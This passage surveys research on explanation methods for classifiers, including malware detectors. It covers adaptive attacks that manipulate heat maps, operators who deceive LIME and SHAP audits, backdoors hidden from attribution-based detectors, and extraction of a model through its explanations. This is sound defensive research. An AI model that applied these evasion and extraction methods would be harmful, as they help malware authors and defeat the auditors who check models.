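The words "every classifier" matter because an explanation can be the same for every file and still reveal the model. A linear detector's gradient doesn't vary with the file, for example, but seeing it once reveals the weights. A robust explanation must not vary much with the input, while a secret one must not vary with the model. A faithful explanation has to vary with the model, so giving up robustness doesn't make it secret, and not every pair of these demands can be met together.

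Smoothing and noise move an explanation part of the way towards a constant. With noise of σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives (0.528, 0.472) at A and the reverse at B. An attacker who reads three decimals can still see that the larger feature gets more credit and infer that the score isn't the plain average of x1 and x2, whose gradient is exactly (0.5, 0.5). If the console rounds to one decimal, both files show (0.5, 0.5) and this clue disappears. Rounding rather than smoothing hides it, which fits the finding of Milli and colleagues that SmoothGrad helped someone copy a model about as much as the raw gradient did.

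Adding fresh random noise on each request is worse for honest readers. Suppose the noise on each credit has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two requests for file A would give answers about 0.9 apart on average, so an analyst who reopens an alert finds a different reason for it. An attacker who asks 100 times and averages the answers gets each credit to within about 0.05. The vendor could reuse the same noise whenever someone submits the same file, but the attacker can then average over many trivially altered copies. Formal guarantees for noise therefore come with a limit on the number of requests.

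### Four explainers on three files

Suppose the alarm goes off above 0.95 and there is a third file, C = (0.99, 0.10), with only one strong sign. Four consoles show explanations of the same classifier. The first three also show the score, and the copier assumes the score is made up of two linear pieces that meet without a jump.

| The console shows | A | B | C | Error at A against the gradient | Movement from A to B | Queries needed for a copy |
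|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Smoothed gradient, σ = 0.1, one decimal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 2 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 6 |
| Verdict only | – | – | – | – | – | about 14 |

Each linear piece has two slopes and an offset. If the explanation is the exact gradient, the copier gets all three numbers from one query. If it is the constant, he needs three scores per piece, the same as with no explanation, so the constant leaks nothing extra. If he sees only verdicts and guesses that either feature alone can raise the alarm, he can find each feature's threshold to within 0.01 by halving the interval seven times, but he will have copied only the verdicts.

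In the smoothed row, the vendor loses fidelity at A and gains some robustness but no secrecy. Smoothing hides the classifier at A and B, where the two pieces meet, but C is far from that crease and its explanation is still exact, so the copier can ask about C and its mirror image (0.10, 0.99). The robustness is also incomplete, because rounding creates a jump elsewhere. Where the credit for x1 crosses 0.55, an arbitrarily small change to the file turns the explanation from (0.5, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.4).

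At A, though, the smoothed answer can help an analyst. If she knows that x1 often misfires on legitimate installers and reads (1, 0), she may dismiss the alarm, although x2 alone would have raised it. If she reads (0.5, 0.5), she has a reason to look at x2.

The malware's author benefits too, because (0.5, 0.5) leads him to lower both features, and he arguably benefits more than the analyst. The answer (0.5, 0.5) would also be correct if the score were the average of x1 and x2, and in that case the alarm would go away once the analyst discounted x1. She has to run the classifier again to learn which case she is in, but he doesn't need to know, because lowering both features by 0.05 clears the file either way.

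### Faithful and steady explanations together

There is a modest three-way conflict that anyone can derive in a few lines. Take a score without jumps, and suppose that at every file within distance ε of x the explanation is within φ of the gradient, and that it moves by at most s over that region. Someone who reads E(x) can predict how the score will change if he turns x into x̃ by calculating E(x) · (x̃ − x). The true change adds up the slopes along the straight line from x to x̃. At each point on the line, the gradient is within φ of the explanation there, which is within s of E(x). Measuring all distances as straight lines,

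| f(x̃) − f(x) − E(x) · (x̃ − x) | ≤ (φ + s) · ε

So the more faithful and robust the explanation, the better its reader can predict how the score will respond to the changes he can make. This holds for all the files that the robustness promise covers, which are the files the vendor thinks the reader can reach. A vendor can't keep φ and s near zero and also prevent the reader from making these predictions.

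The exact gradient at A has φ = 0 but can change by 1.41, so the bound allows a large error. According to the gradient, lowering x1 from 1.00 to 0.94 should cut the score by 0.06, but it cuts it by only 0.01.

The inequality doesn't prove the strong claim, for three reasons. First, it doesn't bound marginal leakage, because an attacker who sees scores can measure the slopes with one extra query per feature, though an explanation would still save him many queries against a detector with thousands of features. Second, the bound requires the gradient as its reference. SHAP values can be far from the slopes, and the score of a boosted-tree detector changes in jumps, so the argument doesn't cover the most common kind of malware classifier. Third, the inequality doesn't cover what an explanation reveals about training data.

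### Hardening the classifier instead

Replacing the two-feature classifier's ReLU with softplus (β = 10) removed its conflict between fidelity and robustness. But an attacker who guesses this design can recover the entire classifier from the explanation of A alone, (0.525, 0.475), by solving for β, since ln(0.525/0.475)/0.01 ≈ 10. The softplus version therefore reveals at least as much as the original.

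Training a neural network for robustness may also make it leak more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six ways of making image classifiers robust, and all six made it easier to tell which images a model had trained on. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training raised the accuracy of the best membership attack from 57.4% to 75.7% (guessing would get 50%). On photographs of faces it rose from 55.9% to 68.8%, and on pictures of clothing from 57.1% to 64.5%.

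Their reason is plausible. Robust training keeps verdicts constant around each training example, which increases that example's influence on the model. The robustly trained CIFAR-10 model classified 96% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap by attacking an image and checking how confident the model remains.

Later work complicates this account. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) examined whether some robust models might also be more private. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a stronger attack called LiRA, which compares the model's confidence in a record with the confidence of many similar models, some trained on that record and some not. They measured the share of training images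 the attack identified when it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 images from outside the training set.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| Plain adversarial training (PGD) | 23.8% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial training that also perturbs the weights (AWP) | 10.6% | 39.9% |

Adversarial training increased leakage again, but the amount varied widely, and the AWP figure for CIFAR-10 is within noise of the ordinary model's. Li and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained models, more robustness did not necessarily mean more leakage. The percentages may be too high for a carefully trained model. Their ordinary models fitted every training image, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that much of LiRA's advantage disappears when developers prevent overfitting, which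 they can do without reducing accuracy.

The link looks tighter for attacks that reconstruct faces from a model's weights. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, used a separate classifier to judge whether each reconstructed face was recognisable as the right person. With a standard classifier as the judge, the attack succeeded on 82% of attempts against an undefended model and 43% against an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training seemed to protect people. When an adversarially trained classifier judged the same pictures, the success rates were 46% for the undefended model and 90% for the adversarially trained one.

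With this judge and stronger attacks, a formula based on accuracy and robustness, fitted to a few types of model, predicted leakage fairly well for other types (pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without a matching loss of robustness.

Vendors probably worry more about copying. On that, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which extraction attacks were often more effective on adversarially trained models. It also cites mixed findings on whether training for privacy makes a model less robust.

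The Song, Li and Smith experiments show that hardening can raise an attacker's success even when he has seen no explanation, but none isolates what an explanation adds. They all used images, so a vendor of boosted trees can't tell from them whether hardening would have the same effect on its detector.

### Which versions of the claim survive

The exact version of the impossibility holds for any classifier the attacker doesn't already know, and it doesn't involve robustness. Almost by definition, a reader learns something new from an exactly true explanation of the classifier that he couldn't have worked out himself. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) recounts a parallel result in data privacy. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that for any release of non-trivial information about a database, some reader with the right background knowledge could learn something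 new about an individual.

Cryptography doesn't get around this. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a vendor prove that a LIME explanation came from the model it committed to, without showing the weights. In tests on neural networks, generating a proof took at most a minute and a half. The proof is guaranteed to reveal nothing beyond the verdicts and explanations, but it doesn't reduce what the explanations reveal.

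But new information need not help an attacker, so the exact version doesn't set a minimum for the marginal leakage ℓ. An approximate version would have to give that minimum for a given φ and s. Nobody seems to have proved one, and a bound that covers every attacker looks unlikely. Khouna and colleagues found that the less exact counterfactuals produced better approximate copies, so ℓ can fall as fidelity rises. The bound (D − s)/2 does hold for classifiers with neighbouring files whose faithful explanations differ, and the bound (φ + s) · ε holds for scores without jumps.

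If the three properties are judged relative to a task, the answer depends on whether the analyst and the attacker are asking the same question. They are if the console explains what would make a file count as harmless. If the analyst's question is narrower, a vendor can come close to having all three. Suppose the analyst asks only whether the alarm would still be raised without x1. The true answer is yes for both A and B, and it stays yes under small changes to either. An attacker could learn this by submitting one altered file, so the answer saves him only one query.

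Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, apply a similar idea to models made of logical rules. Their method, Faithful Defense, produces completely faithful explanations that reveal as little as possible about the decision boundary. The two-feature detector amounts to two rules, "flag if x1 is above 0.95" and "flag if x2 is above 0.95". A console could explain both A and B with the x1 rule, which is true of both files and keeps the x2 rule hidden. A malware author who lowered x1 in response would still get caught. The x2 rule stays hidden until someone submits a file like (0.10, 0.99), which the console can explain truthfully only with that rule.

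## Adaptive attacks on explainers hardened against manipulation

Researchers have proposed many hardened explainers, which are explanation methods, or the models they explain, changed to resist manipulation. The usual evidence that one works is that known attacks fail against it. This evidence is weak if the attacker didn't know about the change. An **oblivious attack** ignores the defence, while an **adaptive attack** is designed with knowledge of the defence to defeat it.

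A console explains the detector with the score max(x1, x2) using SmoothGrad with noise of σ = 0.1, and rounds the result to one decimal. An attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing changes file A = (1.00, 0.99) into file B = (0.99, 1.00), because this flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The attack fails because the console shows (0.5, 0.5) for both files. An attacker who knows about the smoothing and the rounding instead lowers x2 in file A from 0.99 to 0.98. This raises the credit for x1 from 0.528 to 0.556, and the console now shows (0.6, 0.4). The defence still helps, since the second attacker moves the explanation much less than the first could have moved an undefended one. But a vendor that tested only the first attack would wrongly conclude that nobody could move its explanations.

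### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

The best-documented case against testing defences only with attacks that ignore them comes from work on protecting classifiers' verdicts rather than their explanations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences with full knowledge of each one's design and weights. They circumvented all thirteen, at least in part, and most were no better than an undefended model or another simple baseline. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams confirmed the results.

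Nearly all of these defences had already passed a nominally adaptive test run by their own designers, but the attacks in those tests were poor. Three examples, all on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, show how large an effect this had.

| Defence | Flaw in the designers' attack | Accuracy under that attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it | It averaged the results of several weak attacks | about 57% | 43.9% |
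| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | It did not average over the random deletions | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, which checks each verdict with a detector for that class | It tried to fool every detector when one was enough | 30% | 11% |

Without Mixup Inference, the same model scored 42.5%, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives over 40% on the same type of network.

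The published numbers often contained warning signs. Mixup Inference reported that one model did about as well against an adaptive attack as against an oblivious one. An attacker who knows the defence should do much better than one who doesn't, so this suggests the adaptive attack was weak. In another paper, two attacks that normally perform within a few points of each other succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code left out a standard step. Their own attack reduced that model's accuracy to 0% without ever triggering the defence's detector.

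They also state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Resisting a list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, even if the list includes adaptive attacks on other defences. Automated attack tools don't solve this. AutoAttack, one of the best, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-built attacks broke completely.

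A successful attack is much better evidence than a failed one. An attack that changes an explanation shows that the defence fails against at least that attacker, whereas a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Attacks on explanations can go wrong in more ways, because they usually have to meet two goals at once, one for the classifier's verdict and one for the explanation.

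### AmI, which failed against an attacker who ignored it

Some defences use explanations to protect a classifier's verdicts. They assume that a classifier fooled by an adversarial example has decided on unusual grounds, and that looking inside the model will reveal this. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (AmI) applied this idea to face recognition. It finds the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, then builds a second copy of the network that strengthens those neurons and weakens the others. If the two networks name different people, AmI rejects the image as an attack.

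*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that AmI, which flags an image when a second network disagrees with the original, is not robust. Carlini didn't tailor his attack to AmI. He altered each image by at most 0.01 per pixel until the original network confidently named the wrong person, then checked whether the second network agreed. If it didn't, he tried another wrong person. The median number of attempts was 25, and he eventually succeeded on every image. AmI detected 0% of these attacks and falsely rejected 9.9% of unaltered images.

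This was an oblivious break. The attacker needed to know whether the defended system had accepted each attempt, but not how the defence worked. Carlini expected an adaptive attack to be far more efficient.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, replied that Carlini had tested AmI at a bad setting. The parameter β, which is 60 by default, controls how strongly the second network boosts the recognisable features. Ma and colleagues used Carlini's published code to generate 6,705 adversarial images. AmI caught none of them at β = 60 and all of them at β = 5.

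The reply doesn't show that AmI withstands Carlini's attack. Ma and colleagues tested β = 5 on images that the attack had selected to evade the detector at β = 60, and didn't rerun the attack against the new setting. They also give no false-alarm rate for β = 5, and a detector that rejected every image would catch every attack too. In three examples they print, the second network predicts neither the right person nor the person the original network predicted, which hints at a similar problem. A network altered this much may also disagree with the original about unmodified photographs.

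More seriously for AmI, Ma and colleagues found that at its default setting it caught 19% of one kind of patch attack, in which the attacker alters a small part of the picture. The published figure was 97%. They matched the published rates only by choosing a different β, between 8 and 19, for each kind of attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack is coming.

An attacker who controls both the verdict and the explanation removes the evidence that such defences look for. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang et al., 2020) is an early source for two such attacks, one that changes both and one that changes only the verdict. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) measured how well the second works on undefended image classifiers explained with Grad-CAM. Their attack made every verdict wrong. The heat maps moved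 by about 0.001, on a scale where two clearly different maps are at least 0.1 apart, so checking them for tampering would not have revealed the attack.

### Deceiving LIME and SHAP, and catching the deceiver

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2019) introduced a deception in which an operator uses a biased model on real inputs and an unbiased one on the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate.

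*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reproduced the deception on three tabular datasets, about reoffending, credit and crime rates. With LIME, the operator's system distinguished real records from artificial ones with 99% accuracy and gave the biased model's answer on at least 99% of real records. With SHAP, whose artificial records are more realistic, its accuracy was 71% to 85%, and it gave the biased model's answer on 83% to 99% of real records.

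They then built a detector for an auditor who can see only verdicts. The auditor collects real records and gets the system's verdict on each. For any further query, the detector finds the 15 most similar real records and checks whether the new verdict fits theirs. An honest system should be about as consistent on the explainer's artificial copies as on real records, while a deceptive system should be less consistent on the copies because a different model answers them. The detector's score is the difference in consistency between real records and copies.

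| Explainer | Score when the system was honest | Score when it was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that a suitable threshold caught every deception without a false alarm. For SHAP, almost any threshold between 0 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range about as wide as the variation between repeated runs. They found that range by looking at these same results, so an auditor of a new system would have to guess the threshold.

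A companion method discards the altered copies whose verdicts look odd and gives the explainer the rest. On the reoffending data, this returned race to the top of the explanations. The biased model had used race, and the deception had hidden it. One score measures how highly an explanation ranks the features that the model used. With LIME, one version of the deception lowered this score from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31.

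All of these tests used the 2019 deception, by an operator who knew nothing about the detector. Carmichael and Scheirer say they did not consider an operator who deceives only some of the time, and they cite earlier work that found rare manipulation hard to detect. Other researchers have given LIME or SHAP more realistic copies, which are harder for the operator to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer list three such methods that reduce the deception, one of which needs an expert to write constraints by hand.

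*Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports an attack that trains a hidden trigger into a neural network. This detector missed it on all four tabular datasets tested, with scores of at most 0.01 against a threshold of about 0.11. The detector also missed ordinary backdoors, which scored up to 0.026, because it looks for systems that treat artificial inputs differently from real ones, and a backdoored model needn't do that. More worryingly, when the auditor computed Integrated Gradients, the ordinary backdoors stood out, but the new attack's trigger received almost no attribution.

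An operator who runs the explainer can also choose SHAP's background files dishonestly. For the detector max(x1, x2), a background file of (0, 0) gives file A credits of 0.505 and 0.495. A background file of (0, 0.99) gives credits of 0.01 and 0, so the chart for a file with a score of 1.00 is almost empty. The operator doesn't alter the model's outputs, so a test for manipulation that examines only those outputs can't detect the dishonest choice. An auditor who has collected his own records, as Carmichael and Scheirer's auditor does, can prevent this by choosing the background himself. An analyst who reads SHAP values on a vendor's console can't.

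### Defences that only their designers have tested

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) presents **MeTFA**, which makes explanations more stable. It adds random noise to the input many times, explains each noisy copy with any attribution method, and estimates the median score of each feature. SmoothGrad takes the mean instead, which a few extreme values can shift a lot.

The median also allows an exact statistical test. If a feature's true median score were no higher than some value h, each sampled score would have at most an even chance of exceeding h. The chance of ten samples all exceeding h would then be at most 1 in 1,024, so if all ten do, the user can be confident that the median is above h. The same reasoning gives a range that probably contains the median, and MeTFA reports the average of the sampled scores within that range.

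Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA resists both ordinary and adaptive attacks, whether the attacker changes the explanation while keeping the verdict or changes the verdict while keeping the explanation. This is stronger evidence than there is for defences tested only against attackers who don't know about them. However, MeTFA's statistical guarantee only bounds the error from sampling too few noisy copies of a given file. It doesn't rule out manipulation, because the attacker chooses that file.

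Files A and B show the gap. In each noisy copy of A, the larger feature gets all the credit, and x1 is larger slightly more than half the time, however large σ is. The median credit for x1 is therefore 1 at A and 0 at B, and with enough samples MeTFA would converge to (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. SmoothGrad's explanation with σ = 0.1 changes by only 0.08 between the two files. Taking medians protects against a few outliers, but near a crease like this one it can be less robust than taking means. For the same reason, it is more faithful to the gradient.

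*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) presents a defence against backdoors that falsify explanations, and tests it on three types of attack and three explanation methods. After the defence, the median correlation between the repaired explanations and the originals was nearly 1 for Grad-CAM and the related Relevance-CAM. The results for plain gradients were less convincing. A more demanding test is one in which the attacker trains the model expecting this defence, since he plants the backdoor before the owner applies any defence.

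**DiffGradCAM** changes the explainer instead of the model. Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, but a verdict depends on how that score compares with the scores of the other classes. Adding the same amount to every class's score would leave the verdicts unchanged but could change Grad-CAM's heat maps. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) explains the contrast between scores, which such a change does not affect. The paper also introduces the attack it defends against, which trains a model so that its heat maps highlight meaningless places, such as the image border, while its accuracy stays the same. In a test on a security task, telling real irises from fakes, the attack altered the heat maps of Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, and DiffGradCAM held up better. This is a good argument for explaining contrasts, but the attack was aimed at DiffGradCAM's predecessor, and Tramèr and colleagues found this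 kind of evidence unreliable.

### Retesting ATEX, CRC and RAR

Three other hardened explainers had mostly had this kind of evidence until Hahnemann and colleagues retested them. All three retrain the model.

- **ATEX** trains on altered inputs, moved in directions that should leave the score unchanged. It comes from *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021).
- **CRC** penalises differences between the explanation of an input and the explanation of a randomly altered copy.
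- **RAR** trains on attacked inputs and penalises differences between their explanations and those of the clean inputs.

ATEX and CRC therefore never see a worst-case input during training, only inputs that someone moved in a fixed or random way.

Hahnemann and colleagues compared these with plain adversarial training, in which the developer attacks only the verdicts, not the explanations. They used three versions. PGD-AT trains on attacked images with their correct labels, TRADES penalises any difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and MART puts more weight on images the model misclassifies. They also built an explanation-aware version of each, which trains on attacks against explanations and penalises their effects.

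The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network, ResNet20, explained with Grad-CAM. The attacker had full knowledge of the hardened model, could change each pixel by at most 8/255, a common limit for images, and had 500 steps to improve each attack. The researchers searched for the best attack settings separately for every hardened model, running 435 searches in total. Including training, the whole study takes about 16,320 hours on high-end graphics processors.

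#### A naive attack would have hidden the failures

Before testing any defence, they checked the attack on undefended models. The goal was to make the verdict wrong and the heat map look like a square in the corner of the image. They tried three ways of changing the verdict.

| How the attack pushed the verdict | Verdicts still correct | Explanations fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct class | 12.7% | 22.6% |
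| Towards a random wrong class | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| Towards the likeliest wrong class | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The first way is the obvious one and is standard for attacks on verdicts alone, but it does badly here because the model's error has no upper limit. The attack can always gain by making the model more confident in its wrong answer, so it does that and does little to change the heat map. Even against a useless defence, this attack would have left three-quarters of the explanations in place.

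The number of attack steps matters too. The accuracy of the verdicts under attack settled early, but the heat maps kept getting closer to the target for at least 200 steps. One test in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* measured verdicts under a single-step attack, which is a weak test even for verdicts.

#### How the study measured success

The study compares two heat maps by their mean squared difference. Write h for the heat maps of the original model and h* for those of the hardened one, with x a clean image and x̃ its attacked version. The main measures are averages over the test images:

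- movement under attack, the difference between h*(x̃) and h*(x)
- distance from the attacker's target, the difference between h*(x̃) and the target map
- explanation drift, the difference between h(x) and h*(x)

The study also reports a fooling rate, the share of attacked images whose heat map ended up close enough to the target. Seven people judged whether sample maps looked like the square, and the threshold was set at 0.084, the value that best matched the majority's judgments. This makes the fooling rate easier to interpret than a raw distance.

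Drift matters because a model's heat maps wouldn't change under attack if it gave every image the same one. Hahnemann and colleagues observe that RAR's training objective would reward such a model. Earlier studies of training against explanation attacks examined only the hardened model, so they couldn't have detected this. Hahnemann and colleagues call drift "explanation fidelity", but, as with Manna and Sett's chest X-ray classifiers, high drift doesn't prove that the new explanations are false.

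#### What failed and what held

The table gives the results when the attacker keeps the verdict and aims for the square.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Drift | Explanations fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0 | 99.8% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 0.108 | 38.4% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 0.050 | 30.8% |
| RAR, trained on attacks that keep the verdict | 87.1% | 0.093 | 98.3% |
| RAR, trained on attacks that change it | 82.1% | 0.038 | 0.4% |
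| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.044 | 0.3% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.036 | 0.3% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.047 | 0.1% |
| Explanation-aware TRADES, trained on attacks that keep the verdict | 88.1% | 0.045 | 0.2% |

ATEX and CRC reduced the fooling rate, but about one in three manipulated files still worked, and an attacker who can prepare several needs only one. When the attacker also changed the verdict, ATEX still let through 22.2% of the manipulated explanations and CRC 31.1%, and hardly any verdicts were right. CRC did especially badly because it also lowered accuracy by about 15 points and caused the largest drift.

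The strangest result in the study is that the RAR model trained on the attack it then faced failed almost completely, while the one trained on a different attack held up. Hahnemann and colleagues had searched for good training settings and found none that worked for RAR against attacks that keep the verdict unchanged, so the failure may reflect poor training and not a flaw in the idea. Either way, a vendor who hardened a model against the exact attack it feared could have ended up with almost no protection.

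Plain adversarial training, which does not use explanations, prevented nearly all manipulation. When the attacker tried only to move the heat map as far as possible, it moved by 0.017 to 0.023, compared with 0.329 on the undefended model, 0.294 with RAR, 0.175 with CRC and 0.098 with ATEX. Plain adversarial training was also faster, taking about 95 seconds per pass over the training data, compared with about 600 for the explanation-aware versions and 757 for ATEX.

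Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that explanation-aware training currently brings little or no benefit, but the last row of their table is an exception. Explanation-aware TRADES kept 88.1% accuracy, eight points more than plain TRADES, and stopped the attack just as well. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the attacker also targeted the verdicts, but a vendor worried only about attackers who keep an alarm and spoil its explanation might still prefer it.

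The CIFAR-10 study by Chen, Huang and colleagues challenged earlier claims that adversarial training protects explanations. It found that the apparent protection arose mainly because the explanations started further from the attacker's target. Movement under attack doesn't depend on the target's distance, and with TRADES the heat maps moved towards the square by only 0.013, compared with 0.163 on the undefended model. Adversarial training therefore does protect explanations, at least for Grad-CAM and this attack.

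Nobody knows why adversarial training works, as Hahnemann and colleagues acknowledge. Its success is consistent with Tan and Tian's theorem that a robust model has robust explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that adversarially trained models often have sharper and sparser gradients and rely more on shapes, which may leave an attacker fewer stray pixels to exploit. Neither the theorem nor this observation explains why adding a penalty for bad explanations so often made results worse.

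#### What plain adversarial training does not fix

Hardening the models against manipulation cut their accuracy on ordinary images from 91.9% to between 74.6% and 79.8%, so they made at least twice as many mistakes. A malware vendor couldn't accept that, because nearly all the files it scans are harmless and most of the extra mistakes would be false alarms.

Robust explanations also don't expose an attacker who changes the verdict while keeping the explanation the same. On the adversarially trained models, this attacker left only 31% to 38% of verdicts correct, and the heat maps changed by less than 0.02. The undefended model got no verdicts right, so the training helped, but only by protecting the verdicts.

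Hardening explanations gave verdicts little protection in the 2026 study. ATEX and CRC raised accuracy under an ordinary attack on verdicts from 4.9% to about 10%, while plain adversarial training raised it to between 41% and 49%. Baniecki and Biecek do describe one training method whose designers reported that hardening explanations also hardened verdicts.

This study shows more firmly that ATEX and CRC can be broken than that plain adversarial training resists attack. However, it tested both defences outside the conditions they were originally evaluated in. The ATEX paper evaluated mainly plain gradients, the CRC paper tried several gradient-based methods but not Grad-CAM, and RAR was built for Integrated Gradients. The defences may do better on those explanation methods. The evidence for plain adversarial training is that one family of attacks failed after a careful search for settings.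 Tramèr and colleagues call for a stronger test, with an attack designed by hand around each defence's weak points. Still, the usual warning signs of a weak evaluation are absent, because accuracy under ordinary attacks matched earlier publications and the attacks had enough steps to converge.

The study also covers only one small dataset, one small network and one explanation method, because testing more would have taken too much computation. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger models but leave that for others to test. The results don't apply directly to malware detection, since Grad-CAM can't explain boosted trees and a per-pixel limit doesn't suit programs. Rajhans and Khawarev came closest to a test on security data with their retrained phishing classifier, but they didn't measure how much its explanations changed.

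## Adaptive attacks on explainers hardened against leakage

A vendor worried about leakage can hold back part of each explanation, remove a sensitive feature, perturb the scores, return noisier counterfactuals, or stop explaining verdicts. An attacker who wants to manipulate an explanation has to beat whatever the console displays, but one who only wants information can compute a substitute for whatever the vendor hides, or retrain his tools on the altered explanations. Oksuz and colleagues observe that researchers often test such defences against a fixed attacker, who does neither.

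### Withholding part of the explanation

For a table of features, LIME attaches each feature's weight to a range of values, such as "between 40 and 90 imported functions", so the reader also learns the ends of the range, called bin edges. Autolycus, an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, uses the weights and edges to copy a classifier. It starts from one known input per class, picks the three features with the largest weights, and makes new inputs by moving one feature at a time just past an edge. It submits these, reads their explanations, and repeats until it runs out of queries. Then it trains a copy on the classifier's answers.

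The mildest defence shows the weights but hides the edges. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six public tabular datasets, none about security, with five types of classifier, including decision trees and random forests.

They first tested the parts of Autolycus separately. Picking features by weight worked no better than picking them at random. On average it lowered surrogate agreement by 0.2 points with SHAP and 0.6 with LIME, though in single cases it raised agreement by as much as 9.8 points or lowered it by as much as 15.4. Stepping from an edge instead of from the feature's current value, however, raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for a logistic regression on a dataset about crops.

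The edges behind the 41-point gain describe LIME's background data, not the classifier. By default, LIME puts them at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each feature in that data. If a quarter of the background files have x1 above 0.4, LIME would describe file A = (1.00, 0.99) as having "x1 above 0.4" for a detector that raises its alarm when max(x1, x2) is above 0.95. It would use the same range if the score were min(x1, x2). The edges presumably help the attacker by showing him how widely each feature varies, so his queries spread out instead of crowding around the first few inputs.

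Anyone with similar data can compute percentiles. In the 12 cases where the service's edges had clearly helped, Magara and colleagues let the attacker use edges from his own data instead, and he did 0.7 points better on average, a difference within the noise. On the crops, edges computed from one example of each of the 17 crops raised agreement by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. One example per class helped less on handwritten digits recorded as pen positions, where an attacker copying a logistic regression gained 12.9 points, compared with 18.6 with the service's edges.

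LIME can also choose its bin edges from the classifier's predictions. The attacker imitated these edges too, using two inputs per class and the classifier's predictions for them. Depending on the case, the attacker's edges ranged from 2.7 points better to 3.7 points worse than the service's.

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. It creates new inputs by mixing and altering known ones, discards those too unlike real data, and submits the ones furthest from the inputs it already has. It then takes pairs of inputs with different verdicts and runs eight steps of binary search between them to find where the verdict changes. It uses its remaining queries as Autolycus does, but with randomly chosen features and its own edges. Surrogate agreement, averaged over their cases, was as follows.

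| What the attacker uses | Data with continuous features | Categorical data |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| The service's weights, with its edges withheld | 63.3% | 82.4% |
| The service's weights and edges (Autolycus) | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| Random features and his own edges | 73.7% | 82.8% |
| CUTPURSE | 79.6% | 81.1% |

On data with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat the defended Autolycus by 16.3 points and even the undefended one by 6.9. On categorical data it did worse than both. Edges are meaningless there, because the software had numbered the categories in an arbitrary order and LIME treated the numbers as quantities. CUTPURSE also sometimes trailed both versions of Autolycus when the budget was only 100 queries, since it spends up to 55 of them on its first two stages.

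Malware tables usually mix continuous features, such as file size, with binary ones, such as whether the file imports a particular function. The test data had between 7 and 30 features, far fewer than a commercial detector uses. The attack also assumes that the attacker can read the classifier's probabilities, knows what type of classifier it is, and has some realistic inputs. The last condition is probably the easiest for a malware author to meet, by collecting files.

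The attacker may not be able to collect every kind of example, though. When Magara and colleagues gave him examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges beat his own in all eight cases, by 5.4 points on average. With 11 crops or 7 digits, the advantage was 1.2 points. Even with the smaller sets, his own edges added 20.4 points over having none, and the missing examples hurt his results much more than the missing edges did.

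### Did the defence fail, or was there little to protect?

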